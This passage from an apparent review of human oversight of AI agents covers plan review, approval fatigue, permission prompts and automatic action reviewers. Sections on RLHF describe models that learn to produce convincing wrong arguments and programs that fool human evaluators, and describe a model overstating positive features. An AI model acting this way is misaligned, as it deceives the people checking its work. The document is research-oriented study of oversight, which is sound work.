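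Changes in meaning are much harder to notice when an instruction comes back in free prose. Pilots mostly repeat the controller's words, so a wrong number or a missing item has some chance of standing out. An agent restating a request in its own words changes almost all the wording, and the user has to work out whether any of the changes alters the meaning. The claim that free prose is harder to check is an inference, since pilots don't give free-prose readbacks to compare against.

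Users can at least reread an agent's text. Aviation has been moving some instructions from the radio to written messages for similar reasons. Lennertz and colleagues point out that a pilot can reread a written message, and that accents and fast speech can't garble it. But the pilot can still misread it, and the controller can still send an instruction they didn't intend. Agents already receive requests in writing, so most of the errors that remain for their users are kinds that writing doesn't prevent.

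### Confirmations in dialogue systems and database queries

Spoken dialogue systems, such as automated telephone booking lines, can confirm a request in two ways. Explicit confirmation asks about the detail directly, as in "You want to fly to Boston. Is that right?" Implicit confirmation includes the detail in the next question, as in "What day do you want to fly to Boston?" Implicit confirmation is quicker when the system has understood, but a caller who said "Austin" has to ignore the question about the date to object to the city.

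The Moses experiments give some reason to expect that people would miss more errors with implicit confirmation. Readers caught the wrong name more often when the sentence drew attention to it, and the booking question draws attention to the day instead. An agent can confirm implicitly by accident. Suppose it asks, "Should I use 60 or 90 days as the cut-off for deleting old branches from the server?" The question reveals that the agent has misunderstood, but the user may be thinking only about the number of days. If they answer "90", the agent will probably treat this as approval of the rest.

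Programs that translate ordinary questions into database queries have a related problem, because someone who can't read the query has to rely on a plain-language paraphrase of it. Suppose a manager asks for "sales last quarter", meaning the company's financial quarter, August to October, but the program writes a query for July to September. The manager couldn't notice the mistake from the paraphrase "total sales for last quarter", which fits both periods, but could notice it from "total sales from 1 July to 30 September".

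Whether the manager sees the dates or just "last quarter" can depend on how the program produces the paraphrase. If it works from the query, it can include the dates, because the query can't run without them. If it works from the manager's question, it can repeat "last quarter", and the paraphrase may sound right whatever the query does. An agent that restates a request before choosing its actions has no commands to describe yet, so it can avoid repeating the user's ambiguity only by settling the details first. Even when the paraphrase gives the dates, the manager has to compare them with the quarter they had in mind, and controllers have missed contradictions as plain as left and right.

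## Judging a plan one could not have written

A manager can check "total sales from 1 July to 30 September" in a plan just by remembering which quarter they meant. Many plans are harder to check, because a user may know exactly what they want and understand every sentence, yet be unable to tell whether the steps will achieve it.

People often argue that it shouldn't matter much if a reviewer couldn't have written the plan, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. A hard sudoku can take an hour to fill in but only a minute or two to check. If plans were like sudokus, people could safely supervise agents far more capable than themselves.

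### When checking is easier than producing

A finished sudoku is easy to check because the rules are complete and everything they apply to is on the page. Someone reviewing a plan knows some rules that aren't written down, which is an advantage over the agent. But the reviewer also has to work out the results of the steps, which aren't on the page, and this takes much of the knowledge needed to write the plan.

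It is also harder to rule out flaws than to confirm one. A plan in words leaves many details open, so an agent could carry it out in many ways. Let $B$ be the set of everything that could happen if the agent follows the plan, and $G$ the set of outcomes the person would accept. The plan is sound only if

$$B \subseteq G,$$

meaning that every possible outcome is acceptable. One bad outcome is enough to show that the plan is flawed, whereas showing that it is sound means considering all of $B$. Someone who hears about a particular flaw can often confirm it quickly. Someone who has to search for flaws doesn't know where to look or when to stop.

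Being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee being able to check a solution. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* describes a test in which researchers planted trivial reasoning flaws in solutions to maths problems but left the final answers correct. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since superseded, were at least 90% accurate when solving problems themselves, but they rated up to half of the flawed solutions as flawless. People judged these solutions with 75% accuracy. A reviewer who approves a plan because it reaches the right outcome may likewise be overlooking flaws in its reasoning.

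### A survey that isn't anonymous

Suppose a manager at a company of 200 people asks an agent to run an anonymous staff survey. The manager means that nobody, including the manager, should be able to find out who wrote what. The agent proposes this invented plan:

> I'll email everyone a link to the survey. I'll turn each email address into a code with SHA-256, a standard one-way function, so that I can stop people from answering twice without storing their names. Your spreadsheet will list each code with its answers, but no names or addresses.

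Every sentence is true. "One-way" means that nobody can run the function backwards to turn a code into an address. But the same address always produces the same code, and the company has a list of all 200 addresses. Anyone with that list can run it through the function in less than a second and match every answer to a name.

The manager could read this plan repeatedly without seeing the problem. With "clean up old branches", users already knew the missing fact, but here it concerns how the function behaves. The technical detail also makes the plan sound safer.

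If the agent took "anonymous" to mean that the spreadsheet contains no names, it misread the manager's intent, and the plan does what the agent set out to do. If it understood the request, it chose a bad method. The manager doesn't need to know which happened, because the same question applies either way. The manager should ask whether someone with the staff list could work out who wrote an answer, but would need some reason to think of asking.

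### Checking the rules for a robot

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can tell if a set of rules guarantees a goal. They showed 62 people the starting positions for a simple game of capture the flag, along with a formal specification, a set of precise rules for a robot's movements. The robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any opponents. Participants judged whether every route that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no route could obey the rules at all. Each person judged 30 cases and earned a bonus for each right answer.

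For example, the rules might tell the robot to reach the flag and return but not to stay clear of an opponent. Some routes that follow these rules would still win, so anyone who imagines only a winning route would think the rules are fine.

On average, participants got 45% of the cases right. Half the specifications in the pool were sound, so someone who approved everything would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about the sound specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning route. However, participants got no credit for rejecting a flawed specification for the wrong reason, even though such a rejection would still stop a bad plan in a real review.

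Participants were barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The thirteen who were familiar with formal methods, the field that uses such specifications, were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

Participants saw the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. The difficulty was apparently in working out what the rules allowed, not in reading the symbols. A plan in plain English may likewise be easier to read than code without being much easier to judge.

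A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), asked 55 people only whether each specification was valid. They got 65% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Two of the groups had to support their answers by drawing three winning routes to approve a specification, or a losing route to reject it. For one of these groups, software checked that the routes obeyed the rules.

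| | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples required | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples required and checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although with about 15 people per group the study could have missed a modest benefit. Without the software check, 34% of the routes broke the rules. People who wrongly approved a flawed specification were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. So some people understood the rules but missed what else they allowed, and others rejected a flawed specification for a bad reason.

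Three winning routes can't show that every route wins. One participant took a more promising approach by imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the rules would let it. The manager could review the survey plan the same way, by imagining a colleague who wants to identify the critics and asking what would stop that colleague.

### Experts and novices

Expertise seems to help most when it covers what the steps do. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed silent defects more than three times as often as beginners. Expertise mattered much less in the robot experiments. Siu and colleagues found only a weak correlation (about 0.28) between familiarity with formal methods and accuracy, and Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of either that familiarity or education.

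The formal methods experts knew the notation but may have had little practice looking for ways a specification could go wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that training in auditing might help more than training in writing rules. Hurley and colleagues propose testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes for a living.

Experts in a subject still miss many errors when they review AI output. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that assesses teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in its output, experts caught 44% of them and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

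An expert can't replace the requester either. A security specialist would probably notice the problem with the survey codes at once, but couldn't tell from the request whether the manager also wanted the answers broken down by department. That breakdown might identify people in a department of three.

### Training a model on people's approval

Reviewers' blind spots can also affect the text they review. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If people approve some wrong answers because they look right, this training may reward the model for making answers look right even when they are wrong.

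*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small models that are now long out of date. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

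For the reading task, the researchers used ratings from people who had judged similar answers and arguments, and ratings from users of a public website who had compared chatbot responses. For programming, they had too few ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

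| | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The last two columns show what Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate (100% minus the detection rate). In the first version of the reading task, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

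The evaluators were still making an effort. They used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those it wrote before training. But the model's wrong arguments, which had often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence before training, became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs now tended to pass.

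Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers, rewarding a reading answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than it had under the flawed reward. This training did not reward convincing arguments, so evaluators in the reading task often found the explanations weak and said they were unsure. In the programming task they became more confident and better calibrated. Wen and colleagues conclude that the flawed reward had taught the models to exploit people's weaknesses.

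That conclusion is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that they think may explain much of the result. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept the general point that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

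Their criticism is mainly about why the models produced such outputs. Whatever the cause, experienced readers and programmers examined the outputs and approved many that were wrong.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support for the broader claim. Researchers gave Llama-3-8b information about a feature that was positive, negative or unknown. After training on human feedback, the model described the feature as positive in 67.9% of the negative cases and 84.5% of the unknown ones, both significantly more than before. This doesn't show whether readers would have believed the model. Nobody seems to have repeated the human part of Wen and colleagues' experiment with a current model.

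Mitchell and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen with agents through a feedback loop, though they haven't measured it. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, tired reviewers would reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.

### Whether reviewing skill fades

Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Reviewing well takes skills, such as looking for evidence and considering alternatives, that people acquire and maintain by doing the work themselves. People who hand the work to an agent get less practice, and beginners may never develop the skills. Meanwhile, as agents improve, their remaining errors tend to be rare and to take the most skill to catch.

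The evidence they cite is suggestive but indirect. Probably the most relevant source is an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who examined whether doctors' colonoscopy skills declined after exposure to AI. It concerns professionals and a skill they use at work. But an observational study can't easily rule out the effects of other changes over the same period, and spotting abnormalities on a screen is quite different from working out what a plan will do.

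Another study used EEG and found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence. People who get help with an essay presumably do less of the thinking, so their brain activity while writing is weak evidence of what they could do unaided a month later.

The third kind of evidence comes from software developers, who report feeling distant from code that agents wrote and struggling to fix even simple problems in it. This might be a loss of skill, or it might be the same unfamiliarity that programmers feel with a colleague's code.

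Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents act on the user's authority instead of just returning results for the user to evaluate, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This explains why adapting might be hard but doesn't show that skills are declining. Dissanayake and colleagues found no detectable link between experience with agents and fixing silent defects, but they tested only 36 people at a single point in time. A better test would be to plant errors in plans, measure how well the same people catch them before and after a year of heavy agent use, and compare them with people who kept doing the work themselves.

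Any such decline would affect some parts of reviewing more than others. Someone who lets an agent manage Git for a year will still know that they want a tidy computer, but they may forget that branches have local and remote copies. Then even a plan with the words "from the shared server" might not alarm them.

### Critiques from a second model

A reviewer who can't trace the steps could use another model to look for flaws. This could help a lot, because a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. For the survey plan, the model might flag that anyone with the staff list can generate the same codes and match them to names. The manager could test this by giving a technical colleague the spreadsheet and the staff list and asking them to find the manager's own answers.

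Saunders and colleagues reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw critiques written by a model. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics can also invent problems. A reviewer who can't trace the steps may not be able to tell which problems are real.

Later results are mixed. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered four difficult two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They could question a model that they knew was usually right. They got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone got 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

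Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, but their overall score was not significantly higher (73% versus 69%). The arguments made them less willing to follow the model in general, and their confidence was less closely related to whether they were right.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more facts, though it should last longer when the model has misread what the person wants.

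Critics may be more useful when they argue with each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending a different answer. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which defended an answer that might be right or wrong. In another experiment, several people read a debate and the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote.

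| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Debate with a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |

The debate group started ten points below the adviser group, so their final scores differ less than their gains. 58% is still a poor score on a two-option question. Using weaker models as judges wouldn't reliably fix this. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant.

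Approving a plan is more like taking advice from a single adviser than judging a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that users typically review one model's answer, and that in experiments with advisers, many of the participants' mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An agent has no assigned side to defend and is usually right, so its users should fare better than those participants, but they won't see an argument against its plan unless the software is designed to provide one.

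A critique can also narrow what a reviewer looks at. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people and one paper, the narrower spread could easily be chance, but a reviewer who checks only the flaws a critique lists will miss the ones it leaves out.

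Critics may also become less effective as agents get stronger. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared several oversight methods in four games, including debate and finding backdoors in code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, every method succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger, though debate held up best.

A critic is even less able to catch misread intent, because only the user knows what they meant. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a scientific conference that tried out AI reviews of the papers it received. People who commented praised the reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had overlooked, but complained that the AI misread some papers. A critic that sees only "clean up old branches" and the agent's plan can't know which branches the user meant. If it notices the ambiguity, it can ask whether the user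 wants to delete branches from their own computer or from the shared server.

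## Experiments on repeated approval

A question like that helps only if the user reads it before clicking, and several experiments have measured how quickly approval fatigue sets in.

### One dangerous command per session

For the study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a coding environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the researchers were studying. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested the automatic check that screens actions in auto mode on the same commands.

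| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the check caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943 commands, six more than the check alone. Testers rejected 15% of the commands the check blocked but 5% of those it missed, so some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise.

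Testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check caught a steady share of them throughout, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise than the early ones.

Repetition within the session can't explain most of the misses, however. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

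### Reasons to doubt the figures

The testers had no stake in the code, and nothing happened if they approved a bad command, so clicking through the prompts was a sensible way to finish the job. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made some testers more careful, but they didn't know the prompts mattered.

Some testers may also have read the command without understanding it. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, calls them paid developers. Their background matters because skill greatly affected who fixed silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

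The decline from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the two figures therefore describe different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared. If it appeared after a set time, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would tend to be the ones who clicked fastest. If careful testers always caught 30% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always caught 3%, an even mix would catch 16.5% and a group with only one careful tester in 13 would catch 5%, even if nobody's attention had declined. Such extreme sorting is unlikely, so differences between testers probably account for only part of the drop.

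The group of testers who had answered 50 or more prompts was also fairly small. If detection fell steadily from 17% to 5%, the overall rate of 13.6% implies that this group had at most about 300 testers, who caught at most about 15 dangerous commands.

Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or for the check in this study. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected safe prompts at that rate, catching 5% of dangerous ones would be little better than rejecting at random.

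Anthropic also had a product reason to publish, since the article announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. Willison accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't review safely, but points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through. The 89% applies only to plainly dangerous commands, not to ambiguous requests like the 128 that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used to test auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

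A stronger study would randomize the position of the dangerous command for each tester and take money from testers who approved it. It would also include harmless commands that look alarming, to measure false alarms. Afterwards, researchers could show testers the dangerous command again and ask what it does, to separate those who hadn't read it from those who hadn't understood it. Testers would have to bring their own requests for the study to cover misread intent. Ideally, a group with no product to sell would run it.

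### Pop-ups with and without money at stake

Computer security researchers have studied the same problem with warning windows for years. They call it **habituation**, which means that people respond less to something the more often they encounter it.

In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people click "Yes" on a series of pop-up windows as quickly as they could. After one, three or twenty pop-ups, or after 150 seconds of them, the text changed to tell people to click "No" to finish early. When nothing drew attention to the text, the share who responded to the change fell to a third as the number of earlier pop-ups rose. One version made people swipe the cursor across the text before "Yes" would work.

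In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated part of the experiment with the original software. The table shows how many people followed the first instruction in the text to click "No".

| Earlier pop-ups | Plain, 2014 | Plain, repeated | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

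The decline appeared again in the plain version, which started at a lower level. Repetition had not seemed to weaken the swipe in 2014, but the swipe also lost much of its effect the second time.

People sped up almost at once. In the repeat of the plain version, the median time on the last routine pop-up was 9.3 seconds for people who saw one, 3.0 seconds for those who saw three and 2.0 seconds for those who saw twenty. Some of the first nine seconds must have gone into working out the task, but fatigue doesn't explain the early speed-up, because three pop-ups are too few to tire anyone.

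Busse and colleagues then ran a new version with 1,236 people. Participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus whenever they accepted one signed by "Unknown".

In the plain version, seeing twenty routine windows first instead of one raised wrong acceptances by 16 percentage points. The smaller bonus lowered them by 12 points and the larger one by 14. A stake of at most 50 cents therefore offset most of the effect of repetition. This is a good reason to think Anthropic's testers would have caught more if they had had something to lose. People who lost a larger bonus were also slightly more careful afterwards.

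Repetition alone doesn't explain the 16 points, though. To match the earlier phase, Busse and colleagues made unknown messages rarer for the group that had seen twenty routine windows, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Participants also only had to answer pop-ups, whereas a programmer answers permission prompts in the middle of other work.

### Brain scans and eye movements

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, with smaller drops after that. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) found that in regions that had responded more strongly to warnings, activity declined similarly for warnings and neutral images. They also saw activity rise in the default mode network, a set of brain regions linked to mind wandering,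 though this is only indirect evidence of what people were thinking about.

A drop in brain activity could also mean that people are tired of lying in a scanner. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Fifteen people spent half an hour in a scanner on five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Twenty of the pictures were new each day and served as a baseline, because tiredness should weaken the response to new pictures as well as old ones.

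As a warning was repeated, people's brain activity fell and they looked at fewer places on it, both within each day and across the week. Their attention recovered only partly overnight.

Half of the warnings changed their appearance each time, for example by turning red, jiggling or growing larger. Attention to these fell more slowly. The same people saw both kinds of warning in the same sessions, so tiredness can't easily explain the difference.

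### Five warnings a day for three weeks

Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment that comes closer to the pace of plan approval. For 15 weekdays, 102 students downloaded and ranked phone apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app whose permissions included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording audio at any time or selling their browsing data, and had quizzed them to make sure they knew the list. Students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, and 37% of the warnings contained a forbidden permission.

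| Appearance of the warning | Forbidden apps refused at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

Fewer than five warnings a day were enough to cause a large decline, even though the listed permissions varied between apps. Students were also more likely to refuse a forbidden app after a break of a day or more.

Installing a forbidden app never did any harm, so the students may have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues concede this but reply that the same was true for the students who saw changing warnings, who continued to heed them much more often. That is a reasonable answer for the 21-point gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain the 11-point drop among students who saw changing warnings, which could have come from learning, boredom with the task or slower habituation.

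Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Fog of Warnings* that people who get used to ordinary notifications may also pay less attention to security warnings that look like them. Similarly, a user who has clicked through hundreds of permission prompts might click through a plan shown in the same kind of box.

### Alerts in hospitals and clinics

Doctors see far more alerts than the students did, and they see them for years. Medical record software warns them about drug interactions and reminds them about vaccines and tests. They override many of these alerts, and the usual explanation is "alert fatigue."

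In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), Embi and Leonard followed 178 university and community physicians randomly assigned to receive alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial. Response rates fell by 2.7% with each period over 36 weeks but were still between 30% and 40% at the end, a much gentler decline than in the pop-up experiments. The study had no group that received fewer alerts, so the decline could have other causes, such as physicians having already referred their most suitable patients.

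Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two competing explanations for alert fatigue. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. One explanation was overload, where clinicians have too much to sort through and too many alerts are uninformative. The other was desensitisation, where any alert loses its effect as people get used to it.

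The results favoured the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Seeing more patients made no detectable difference. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and the researchers suspect that patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

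Six reminders give little basis for ruling out desensitisation, especially among clinicians who were already receiving thousands a year. The overload figures come from comparing different clinicians, so they don't show that any one clinician became less responsive. Nobody judged whether the overrides were mistakes. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode its repeats 88% of the time, which may often have been the right decision for the patient.

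Removing useless alerts is the obvious remedy, but a lower override rate afterwards doesn't prove that people are reading the remaining alerts more carefully. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug interaction alerts before irrelevant ones were removed and 86% afterwards. The removal alone could explain that drop. If pharmacists had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would still override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

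The timing of alerts may matter as well as their number. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one doctor said that alerts that appear when a doctor opens a patient's chart get in the way because the doctor has opened it for another purpose.

### Habituation, tiredness or learning

The decline Anthropic's testers showed by the fiftieth prompt could come from habituation to the same box, from tiredness, or from learning that requests are usually safe, since they had presumably seen only safe ones. Each explanation implies a different way to restore a reviewer's attention.

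| | Habituation | Tiredness | Learning that requests are usually safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny falls with | repeated similar screens | time and effort | requests that turn out well |
| A night's rest | helps partly | helps a lot | makes little difference |
| A new appearance | helps | helps little | helps little |
| Finding out that an approved request did harm | may help briefly | helps little | helps most |

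Researchers could test this by giving some testers a break before the dangerous command, showing others a redesigned prompt, and letting a third group find out that an earlier approval had caused damage.

Existing experiments support habituation most directly, because changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in attention and people sped up after only a few pop-ups. The evidence on tiredness is weak. Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload, but they measured workload by patients and visits per year, which can't show whether a doctor reads less carefully at the end of a long day.

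Learning could explain both the clinicians' response to repeated reminders and the students' growing willingness to install forbidden apps that never did any harm. Ancker and colleagues compare the clinicians' response to probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding proves useful. But other pressures can produce the same behavior. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

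### What to expect with a few long plans a day

If habituation is the main cause, someone who approves three plans a day should stay more alert than someone who approves 300 prompts, because they see fewer screens and have a night to recover. But the students in the app experiment saw fewer than five warnings a day, and their performance still declined even though the content kept changing. A user whose agent always formats its plans the same way may similarly learn to go straight to the approve button. Varying the appearance might slow this, but it would not reveal that a plan had left out the word "local" or "remote".

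Tiredness would depend more on the length of the plans than on their number. Reviewers would probably miss more errors near the end of a long plan, or in plans that arrive late in the day. None of these experiments used texts long enough to test this.

Plan reviewers should learn from repeated approval as much as anyone, but more slowly, and a night's sleep won't undo what they learn. Suppose a user approves three plans a day and 2% of them are flawed. Over 20 working days, about 30% of such users would approve no flawed plans and could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. Others would approve a flawed plan, never notice the defect, and count it as a success. Most users don't seem to have reached that conclusion yet, since Anthropic reports that people reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

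Asking people for approval less often doesn't by itself make them review requests more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants set rules in advance for which kinds of action an agent could take without asking, could never take, or had to ask about. They saw fewer prompts for actions that went beyond their request than participants using the other two designs, but approved more of them. Participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under these rules. The groups are not fully comparable, because participants who set rules saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to decide case by case, and they may have been more willing to allow those from the start.

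## Usage records, interviews and incident reports

Companies' records of how people use agents cover real requests from users who care about the result, but they don't show which plans were flawed, while an experiment can.

### Prompts approved and plans rejected

Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%, so the share of rejected prompts had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way.

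Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate at which they reject prompts. Someone who clicked through everything would reject both about equally rarely, so many users must be reading plans closely enough to object to something. This counts against the idea that people simply rubber-stamp whatever an agent shows them.

Part of the difference may be that users who switch to plan mode have asked for a plan and presumably want to read it. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

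However, a rejected plan doesn't always mean that the user caught a misreading. A user who asked for a sign-up form might read an accurate plan and realise that the form should also ask for a phone number, or decide that the work isn't worth doing. Anthropic doesn't report why users reject plans.

The closest evidence comes from a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026, which used Claude to sort 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code by apparent reason. In 32% of them, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5%, users had changed their requirements. The 32% figure does not separate the agent's misreadings from facts that the user had never mentioned.

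The 39%, like an approval rate, doesn't measure how many misreadings users catch. Anthropic could learn more by examining what users write when they reject a plan. It could also count how often users who approved a plan later complain that the agent built the wrong thing.

The 39% figure suggests that plans often need changing. People miss more flaws when flaws are rare, so the frequent need for changes may keep reviewers of plans more alert than reviewers of prompts. But if most of the changes are new requests, reviewers are getting practice at thinking of features rather than at checking whether the agent understood what they wanted.

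### Allow rules and bypassed prompts

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through a program such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. It is unclear whether those are percentages of all users or only of those with rules.

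62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

These habits affect what the 97% approval rate means. The rate covers only people who kept at least some prompts. People who write allow rules presumably silence the requests they always approve, so the remaining prompts should be less routine. If so, the rate is more worrying than it first appears, though it doesn't show that any particular approval was a mistake.

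Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, write similar rules. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run every command that begins with "python". One person had set it to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions. Trębacz and colleagues add that users approve commands without fully understanding them because they are tired, lack expertise or both, but don't say how often this happens.

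OpenAI's article gives an approval rate of about 99%, but for an automatic reviewer, not for human users. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and has to ask before acting outside it. In an illustration based on internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions went outside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each would have interrupted the user. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and left three for the user to decide. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on actions that users had already approved, and it accepted 99.1% of them. This test treats the users' approvals as correct, including any they gave without reading. The article has no figure comparable to the 97% or the 39%.

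#### Watching instead of approving

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In the February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for newcomers.

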